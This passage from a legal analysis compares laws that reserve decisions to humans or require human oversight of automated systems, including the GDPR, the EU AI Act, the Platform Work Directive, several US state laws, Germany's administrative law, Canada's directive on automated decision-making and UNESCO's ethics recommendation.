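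In Frankfurt she can challenge the use of automation itself. If the branch handles forty applications a day and relies on the contract exception, she has a good chance of succeeding with the argument that its staff could have read hers. The recital in the Council's May text would weaken that argument. In London the argument is already irrelevant, and she would have to show that the safeguards were missing or did not work.

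The difference shrinks if the software also uses her health records, because both branches would then need either her explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

The credit agency's position is less clear in both cities. In the EU, the agency needs its own exception for the score but usually has no contract with the applicant. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides how to use personal data, so the agency could argue that the bank's loan contract is enough. In the UK, the SCHUFA judgment does not bind the courts because it came after Brexit, though they may take it into account. A British judge could therefore decide that the bank made the only significant decision.

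## Assigning human oversight under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern software, while those in Article 22 of the GDPR concern decisions. A company that uses AI to make decisions about people will often have to comply with both laws. The Act divides responsibility between two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. A bank that uses scoring software is a deployer, and if it built the software itself, it is also a provider.

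### Is the system high-risk?

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's opening articles as they have stood since July 2026. Under Article 3, an AI system *infers* from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule written by a person, such as one that refuses every applicant under 18, probably infers nothing and so falls outside the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover the refusal. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

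Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring comes under essential services.

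A use on this list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
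- it prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever description it fits. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and must register the system.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, lists tools that schedule interviews or check an applicant's professional membership against an official register as exempt from the high-risk category. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Software that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is also high-risk, although missing one advertisement would probably be too small an effect for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

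According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 6. It counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished human work. Genuine human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it will rarely take the software out of the high-risk class.

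### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly a design rule, requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

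1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

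The second item requires only awareness, so a provider might meet it with a warning and some training material, even if these don't help overseers catch more errors. A later section examines whether they do.

### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to reverse an output probably lacks the necessary authority. The article does not set a number of overseers or a minimum time per case, though "support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job.

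The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when its staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

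### Why these duties rarely reserve a decision

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at every output. Article 26(11) supports this reading, because it requires deployers to inform people about Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. The legislature evidently expected some of these systems to make decisions themselves.

Article 14(5) requires people to confirm each result of one kind of system, and the legislature could have used the same words for the others. Someone could still argue that "effective" oversight that matches the risk must mean human approval of each output when a system is very dangerous, but Article 14(5) makes this hard to accept as a general reading.

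The provider's instructions can still reserve a decision to humans, even where the Act itself does not. If the manual for a medical system says that a doctor must approve every dose, the hospital has to comply, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to use systems as instructed.

### The provisions that do reserve something

Most of the decisions the Act reserves to humans concern *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Checking a traveller's face against her own passport, as a passport gate does, is a different process called verification.

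| Provision | What the Act reserves, and to whom | When | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Confirming a match: at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who check it separately | Before the deployer acts on the match | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers two people disproportionate |
| Article 5(3) | Police use of real-time identification in public places: a court or an independent administrative authority | Before each use | In an urgent case, police may start first and must request authorisation within 24 hours |
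| Article 26(10) | Police use of later identification, for example from recordings, in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person: a court or an administrative authority | Police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours | First identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |

Suppose a stadium uses facial recognition to find banned fans. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers biometric systems only in so far as other laws permit them, so the stadium must first establish that it may use one. If it may, Article 14(5) requires two trained stewards to each confirm that the man at the turnstile is the man in the database before anyone turns him away. It doesn't require them to decide whether to exclude him, so software could lock the turnstile as soon as both had confirmed the match.

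The exception could remove much of the two-person check's practical effect, since police forces and border agencies are obvious users of such systems. But it applies only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate, so an agency can't exempt itself.

Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places except to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must also have passed a law that allows it. To authorise a use, a court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that it is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but if the court or authority then refuses it, they must stop immediately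 and delete the data and results.

The court decides whether the police may search for a person, in what area and for how long, but it does not check the resulting matches.

**Adverse decisions.** Articles 5(3) and 26(10) each add, without exception, that no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest *solely* on the output of such a system. An officer may not arrest a man only because the software matched him, even if the officer made the decision personally and took time over it. Like the French law of 1978, the rule restricts what a decision may rest on, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part. Article 22 also covers similarly significant effects, while the AI Act's rule probably doesn't apply if the police only watch the man more closely after the match.

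### Judges and crime prediction

Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. According to Recital 61, such tools may support judges but should not replace them, and final decision-making must remain a "human-driven activity". The recital excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymizing judgments, from the high-risk class.

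This recital contains the Act's broadest statement that a human must decide, but no article repeats it. A court could use the recital to interpret the Act's duties but would struggle to treat it as a separate prohibition on automated judgments. A country that wants to guarantee a human judge should put the rule in a national statute.

Article 5(1)(d) is binding and prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Human approval does not make such a system lawful. For example, a police force can't use AI to rank residents by how likely they are to commit burglary based only on age, address and temperament, even if a sergeant signs the list.

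The prohibition does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, a detective who already has fingerprints from the scene may use software to help her assess a suspect's involvement.

### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer has taken on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in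 the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. That is fair for solely automated decisions, but the GDPR's right is limited to those. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took a full part, though it does not entitle anyone to have the decision reviewed.

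### A recruitment filter

An employer receives 2,000 applications for fifty interview places. It buys software that scores each CV, invites the top fifty candidates and rejects the other 1,950.

The filter is high-risk. Recruitment is in Annex III, the software profiles the applicants, and its scores determine who gets an interview.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the filter so that the employer's overseer can understand and correct it. In practice she would need to see how the filter reached a score, learn of its known weaknesses (perhaps it marks down career breaks), reverse a rejection and stop the run. Under Article 26, the employer must choose someone who understands recruitment and the software, train her and give her authority to reverse rejections. The employer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell applicants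 that it is using the filter.

The overseer would need 65 hours to spend two minutes on each rejection, and the Act doesn't clearly require her to do so. She could examine a sample, watch for odd patterns and let the other rejections go out, and the employer could still comply with both articles. But the employer would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the rejections she didn't examine.

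A rejected applicant's position depends on how the employer uses the score:

| What she gets | Software rejects her alone | A recruiter considers her file and the score, then rejects her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the employer uses AI | Yes, under the AI Act, and the GDPR requires information about the automated decision | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Human review if she asks | Yes, if the employer relies on the GDPR's contract or consent exception | No right under Article 22 or the AI Act |
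| An explanation | Yes, mainly under the GDPR | Yes, under Article 86, if the rejection affects her seriously enough |

The AI Act adds most when a recruiter makes a real decision (right-hand column). Article 22 of the GDPR no longer helps the applicant in that case, but she can still find out that the employer used a score and what part it played. If the explanation shows that the score reflected a career break for maternity leave, she could use it in a discrimination claim. When the decision is automated (left-hand column), the Act's main addition is an overseer who can correct the filter before anyone complains.

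### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its recitals that delays with technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

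Article 14 now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The same site's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. Until then, the Act does not require the employer with the filter to appoint an overseer or the stadium to have two people confirm a match. The Article 5 prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so the rules on real-time identification and crime prediction already bind police forces.

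The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the date as 2 August 2026. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so the right it grants may already exist. If an applicant invokes it before December 2027, the employer will probably reply that its software does not yet count as high-risk.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone but changed some of the rules around it:

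- **Staff knowledge.** Article 4 used to require companies to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the competence and training that Article 26 requires.
- **Products.** The Commission can limit the application of Article 14, among others, to certain Annex I products if their own safety laws protect people at least as well. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint overseers.
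- **Safety components.** Software solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Fewer products will therefore need oversight under the Act.

### Standards and guidelines on oversight

Companies still lack a finished technical standard for Article 14. European standards bodies have drafted one, prEN 18229-3, and the German standards institute DIN invited public comments on it until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. DIN says the draft is intended primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector, so it may give an employer little help in deciding how many overseers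 to appoint or how many files each should read.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't answer that either. They deal only with classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of the year. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14. Companies in other countries can consult it, but it doesn't bind their regulators.

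## Finding the decisions that statutes name outright

Article 22 of the GDPR defines the decisions it covers by their effect, so someone has to judge whether a decision is serious enough to count. Other laws name the decision itself, such as parole or dismissal, or the person who must make it, such as a judge or a licensed doctor. A reader can often tell from the text alone whether one of these laws applies.

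California uses both techniques. To inventory high-risk systems in state agencies, it considers whether a decision has a "legal or similarly significant effect", according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis of an employment bill. The bill, now law, names two decisions, discipline and termination. It therefore covers a written warning but not the loss of a promotion, which may harm a worker more.

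### Courts and criminal justice

Article 15 of Italy's general law on AI, the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), reserves judicial decisions to humans. When a court uses AI, the *magistrato*, a term that covers public prosecutors as well as judges, always makes every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what orders to issue. AI may help to organise the court's services and handle ancillary administrative work. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act expresses a similar idea but, unlike Article 15, is not binding.

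The hard cases under Article 15 arise when software prepares material for the judge. Software might search 4,000 pages of phone records and show the judge the twenty messages it rates as most relevant. The judge assesses those messages herself, but the software has already excluded the rest. A defence lawyer could argue that choosing the messages is part of assessing the evidence, and the wording of Article 15 doesn't clearly settle whether it is.

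The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the responsible official to make all decisions related to pre-trial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and the rehabilitation of offenders. Software may recommend or predict, but no such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The list starts after the police have done their work, so it probably doesn't cover a police force that lets software choose which streets to patrol.

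The legislature first sent the governor a different version of the bill. WMRA (2025), a public radio station, reported that this version would prevent any decision based solely on AI. A draft from the Virginia General Assembly (2025) has that wording but lacks the sentence about human involvement. BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025) records a recommendation from the governor shortly before enactment, which is probably where the text changed.

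The change matters when a judge always sets bail as the risk score suggests. Under the earlier wording, a defendant could argue that the decision rested solely on the score. The final wording lets the prosecutor reply that a human decision-maker was involved. The defendant could still say that a judge who copies a score hasn't "made" the decision, but that is harder to argue.

In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court told courts to use AI widely, but only as an aid. AI may not replace the judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances, and its results may serve only as a reference. Judges may choose whether to use the tools and may stop using them at any time.

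California has extended the idea to arbitrators, who act as private judges. A law signed on 30 September 2026, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces as *SB 574* (2026), prohibits them from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also prohibits attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. The law defines the reserved decisions by who makes them, so it applies to whatever an arbitrator decides.

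SB 574 has two gaps. It covers only AI that generates content such as text or images, so a statistical model that only estimates damages may not be covered. It also assumes that the arbitrator is a person. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier draft would keep that AI arbitrator out of California-based arbitration. The final text probably does too, though a company could argue that nobody *delegates* anything when both sides choose the AI from the start.

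None of these four texts sets a penalty for the judge or arbitrator who hands over a decision:

| Text | What someone can do about a breach | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 15 | Appeal against the ruling | 10 October 2025 |
| Virginia | Raise any challenge or objection that existing law permits | 1 July 2025 |
| China, court opinion | Appeal in the usual way; the judge remains responsible for the ruling | December 2022 |
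| California, SB 574 | Probably ask a court to set the award aside; attorneys also face sanctions and professional discipline | 1 January 2027, California's usual starting date |

A party can use these remedies only if she finds out what the software did. SB 574 helps a little by requiring arbitrators to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

### Suspending and dismissing workers

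The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". Software can still assign orders, track deliveries and recommend a suspension.

The rule otherwise names specific decisions, but the last phrase covers others according to their effect. If an app leaves a rider's account open but sends her no orders for a month, she could call that equivalent to a suspension. The platform would answer that it has only changed how it ranks riders. The phrase makes the rule harder to avoid, but the two sides have to argue about how serious the effect is, as they would under Article 22.

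The Directive covers much more than taxi rides and food delivery. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform is any service that works at least partly online, responds to customers' requests, organises individuals' paid work and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions, so a translation agency could qualify. The rule on human decisions also protects people who are genuinely self-employed.

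The Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions and terminations beforehand, and it also provides for human review. Short summaries can mislead on this point. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, drawing on a Commission statement, mentions "access to human review of significant decisions", which sounds like human review on appeal.

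Few workers can rely on any of this yet. The Directive entered into force on 1 December 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November 2026. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late. A month earlier, Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had found that no country had fully transposed it.

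A rider in Berlin generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform until Germany passes a law implementing it. For now she can try to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to the CJEU, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked.

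Once a national law is in place, data protection authorities enforce the rule on human decisions. They can impose the GDPR's higher fines, up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

California's law on dismissal is weaker than its nickname, the No Robo Bosses Act, suggests. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) makes the employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the software:

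- **Solely.** An employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee on this basis.
- **Primarily.** The employer must have a human corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. An employee who is disciplined or dismissed must get a written notice, and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.
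- **Less than primarily.** The employer has none of these duties.

Employers therefore have a strong reason to say they relied little on the software. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily". But once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the duties.

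The corroboration may also be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer as slow because her scanner kept failing. If her manager checks only the scanner records, they will support the flag. He may discover the fault if he asks her or looks at her past evaluations, but the law lets him choose which evidence to use.

SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, an employer that dismisses 200 people without a human check would owe $100,000, which a large company might regard as a cost of doing business. Prosecutors can also seek court orders and punitive damages. The law gives employees no separate right to sue, though National Law Review predicts that some will try to sue through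 a California statute that lets workers pursue Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf.

Unions can waive the California law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way, and employers are exempt to the extent that certain federal aviation or defence obligations require the system. The law doesn't cover independent contractors, so the riders who would benefit most from the EU rule have no protection under it unless they are legally employees.

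An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have gone further. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it covered contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Newsom objected to its notification duties and its "overly broad restrictions", HR Dive reported. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), drafts of SB 947 still covered the "deactivation" of workers, the usual word for closing a gig worker's account. The final law uses the word once, in the clause on the burden of proof. A contractor might cite it, but the rest of the law refers only to employees.

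### Denying and providing health care

California's SB 1120, in effect since 1 January 2025, applies when a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for a treatment and the insurer checks whether it is medically necessary. As enacted, the law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity.

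SB 1120 is unusually specific in requiring the human reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary has therefore probably broken the law, even if the decision is right. State regulators can penalise the health plan, and a wilful violation by the plan is a crime.

Software can probably still approve a request, because the prohibition lists only denials, delays and modifications. A plan could also let software reject a claim because the policy excludes the treatment, which doesn't depend on medical necessity. The reason given for a refusal is therefore the first thing for a patient to check.

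Other states have since passed laws on the same decisions, with different wording:

| State | Rule as enacted | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, wholly or partly | 1 September 2025 |
| Maryland, HB 820 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care | 1 October 2025 |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | AI may not be the *sole basis* for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2026 |
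| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial on grounds of medical necessity and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation | 1 July 2026 |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because a plan could combine the software's output with almost any other reason. Arizona's is harder to evade than it looks, because it applies to recommendations from any source. A plan can't get around it by having a junior employee pass on the software's output.

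A second California law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) and signed on 30 September 2026, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the state's licensing laws reserve to a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. AB 1979 doesn't list these functions, so a reader has to find them in the licensing laws. If the legislature later lets unlicensed people perform a task, AI may perform it too, without any change to AB 1979.

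The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The April 2026 version would have barred clinical decisions based solely on software and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a software-based decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, according to the board, facilities only had to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional *retains the ability* to exercise such judgment, and the final law keeps that wording.

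In an emergency department where software ranks patients by urgency, the April draft of AB 1979 would have required a nurse to think about each ranking she approved. The final law probably requires only that she be able to change the ranking, so this part is closer to human oversight than to a reservation. The ban on independent clinical work is still a reservation. Licensing boards enforce the law and can seek an injunction if a facility in effect practises without a licence. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

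Article 7 of Italy's AI law allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. It covers more than any of the American laws, though it sets no penalty of its own.

### Public administration

Germany reserves administrative decisions according to how much choice the official has. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in January 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automated means on two conditions:

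1. A legal provision permits it.
2. The official has neither *discretion*, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes, nor a *margin of assessment*, meaning latitude in judging whether a legal requirement is met.

To apply the second condition, a reader looks at the verbs in the underlying law. If the authority *must* register a car once the owner has supplied the right documents, software can do it, provided a law also permits automation. If the authority *may* grant an exemption, an official has to decide. Marking a state examination usually involves a margin of assessment, which also requires a person.

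This test does not depend on how serious a decision is. A human must decide even a trivial exemption, but software could issue an order that ruins a business if the law leaves no choice about it. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to such an order, though the law that permits the automation can provide an exception to that article.

The discretion criterion makes sense if a human is needed because someone has to weigh the circumstances. Its weakness is that a legislature can remove the human by changing "may" to "must" in the statute. Legislators may be tempted to do this when an agency is short of staff, and citizens would then lose both the official and the flexibility.

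Section 35a sets no fine. Someone who receives an automated decision that the section doesn't allow can object and then ask a court to annul the decision. Separate rules for tax assessments and social benefits allow full automation unless something in the case gives an official a reason to handle it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making measures the expected impact instead. This policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, has applied since April 2019. It covers software that makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client. Before using such software, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is scored as a percentage of the maximum.

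| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A human only |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A human only |

### Scoring a benefit decision in Canada

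A federal department might want software to decide whether to stop a disabled woman's monthly benefit. From the descriptions alone, this decision looks like Level III, because she may fall behind on her rent within weeks, and if she loses her flat, a later repayment won't get it back.

The department must still complete the questionnaire, which covers matters such as how long the effects last, how easily the department can reverse them, whether the clients are vulnerable and what data the system uses. If the answers add up to 56% of the maximum, for example, that is Level III, and a human would have to make the final decision.

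More questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as testing the data for bias, consulting experts and setting up a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for these measures, it may deduct 15% from the impact score. Here the deduction is 8.4 points (15% of 56), which lowers the score to 47.6% and puts the system in Level II. The software may now stop the benefit without anyone looking at the case.

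A project with 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, and the decision stays with a human. A few answers about consultation or documentation could therefore determine whether a person considers the woman's case, although they don't change how losing the benefit would affect her. The deduction can change who decides only for impact scores from 51% to about 58%. A score of 65%, for example, falls to 55%, which is still Level III.

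The deduction gives departments a reason to test their systems properly, and well-tested systems make fewer mistakes. But a drafter who wants to guarantee a human decision for certain benefits should name those benefits, or base the level on the impact score before any deduction.

The Treasury Board has revised both the directive and the questionnaire, so a department should score its system with the current versions. The directive sets no fines, and a department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board. But the directive does require departments to publish their completed assessments, so a disability group could check the answers and dispute the score.

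## Applying UNESCO's clause on life and death decisions

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes irreversibility a separate criterion, alongside life and death, whereas Canada's questionnaire counts the difficulty of reversing a decision as one factor in a score. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had 193 member states when its General Conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

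Two paragraphs reserve decisions to humans:

- **Paragraph 26**, on proportionality, covers decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and scenarios that "may involve life and death decisions". In both, "final human determination should apply".
- **Paragraph 36**, on human oversight, ends with the sentence "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

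Paragraph 36 is easier to quote, but paragraph 26 covers more decisions and has fewer qualifications.

### What the words cover

"As a rule" allows exceptions without specifying what they are or who may make them. A hospital could claim one because a machine reacts faster than a nurse, or because it is short of nurses. Paragraph 11 offers a little guidance. When the Recommendation's principles are in tension, it calls for an assessment of the context that takes account of proportionality and complies with human rights. An exception made to save lives would pass that assessment more easily than one made to reduce spending on salaries.

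Paragraph 26 does not include the qualifier "as a rule", so anyone who relies on an exception to paragraph 36 still has to explain why no human makes the final determination.

The rest of paragraph 36 indicates that ceding a decision means handing over control of it. It says that humans may "choose to rely on AI systems for reasons of efficacy" and that ceding control "in limited contexts" remains their decision, but as a rule they should not cede life and death decisions. A doctor who asks software for a prognosis and then makes up her own mind has not ceded the decision. The text doesn't say whether a doctor who approves whatever the software recommends has ceded it, but the EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR address that problem directly.

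Paragraph 36 also says that an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". That concerns who answers for the result, which is separate from who makes the decision.

UNESCO does not define "final human determination". "Final" suggests that a human has the last word, and if the effect is irreversible, the human must decide before it occurs, because a later review cannot undo a patient's death. Paragraph 38 supports this reading because it separately says that people should have the option of making submissions to a staff member who can review and correct a decision affecting their rights and freedoms. If paragraph 26 required only human review on appeal, it would add little to paragraph 38. It is better read as calling for a prior human decision, at least where the effect is irreversible.

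**Risk of death.** In ordinary English, a surgeon's choice to operate is a life and death decision even if the patient will probably survive. The words "may involve" in paragraph 26 support this reading, so the clause very likely covers some decisions that only carry a risk of death. An insurer's refusal to pay for care, which several American statutes explicitly reserve to humans, would be one if the patient could die without the treatment.

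UNESCO's clause doesn't specify how much risk of death makes a decision a life and death decision. Software that times traffic lights slightly changes many people's chances of dying, but few people would want an official to approve each green light. A workable test is whether a particular person's survival could plausibly depend on the decision, though the clause doesn't include it.

**Irreversible effects.** Paragraph 26 doesn't require the effect to be serious or to fall on a person. Read literally, it covers software that permanently deletes spam as well as software that orders the felling of an old forest. The drafters may well have intended the second, since paragraph 25 mentions harm to ecosystems. Paragraph 40, on explanations, leaves out effects that are temporary, easily reversible "or otherwise low risk". A sensible reader would apply a similar limit to paragraph 26.

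Even with that limit, the criterion extends far beyond hospitals. Paragraph 26 would call for a human determination before the Canadian department stopped the disabled woman's benefit, regardless of the department's mitigation points, because she could lose her flat for good. But the paragraph applies only to decisions that "are understood" to have such an impact and doesn't specify whose understanding counts, so a department could argue that it didn't foresee the eviction.

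### How the wording changed

Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first versions of UNESCO's recommendation. The earliest, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), did not mention life and death. After a public consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, the experts added a sentence on the subject to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Government experts negotiated the remaining changes between April and June 2021 and agreed on UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

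| Date of text | Proportionality (paragraph 26) | Human oversight (paragraph 36, originally 28) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | No mention of human determination | Humans may "have to share control" with AI |
| September 2020 | Final human determination in scenarios that "involve life and death decisions" | Humans may "have to rely on" AI |
| June 2021 | Adds effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse; "involve" becomes "may involve" | Humans may "choose to rely on" AI; life and death decisions, as a rule, stay with humans |
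| November 2021 | As in June | As in June |

The irreversibility criterion was added late in the drafting. On 30 April 2021, GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) quoted a draft limited to life and death. GPD, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, called that "a very narrow set of circumstances". It wanted human determination to be required, or at least available, for every decision with a serious impact on someone's human rights, such as a criminal sentence. Eight weeks later, the text also covered irreversible effects. GPD's criticism may have contributed to the change, but UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the negotiations, doesn't record who proposed it.

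In August, a second GPD article, about the final text, welcomed the "as a rule" sentence as less restrictive than the earlier approach but said it was still too weak. GPD wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights, which is close to the criterion in Article 22 of the GDPR. GPD's criticism of paragraph 36 is fair, but it overlooked the wider wording of paragraph 26. That paragraph now covers the sentencing decision GPD had used as its example, because nobody can give a prisoner back the years he has served. It still doesn't cover a serious decision that is easy to reverse, such as the wrongful refusal of a permit that an office can issue the following week.

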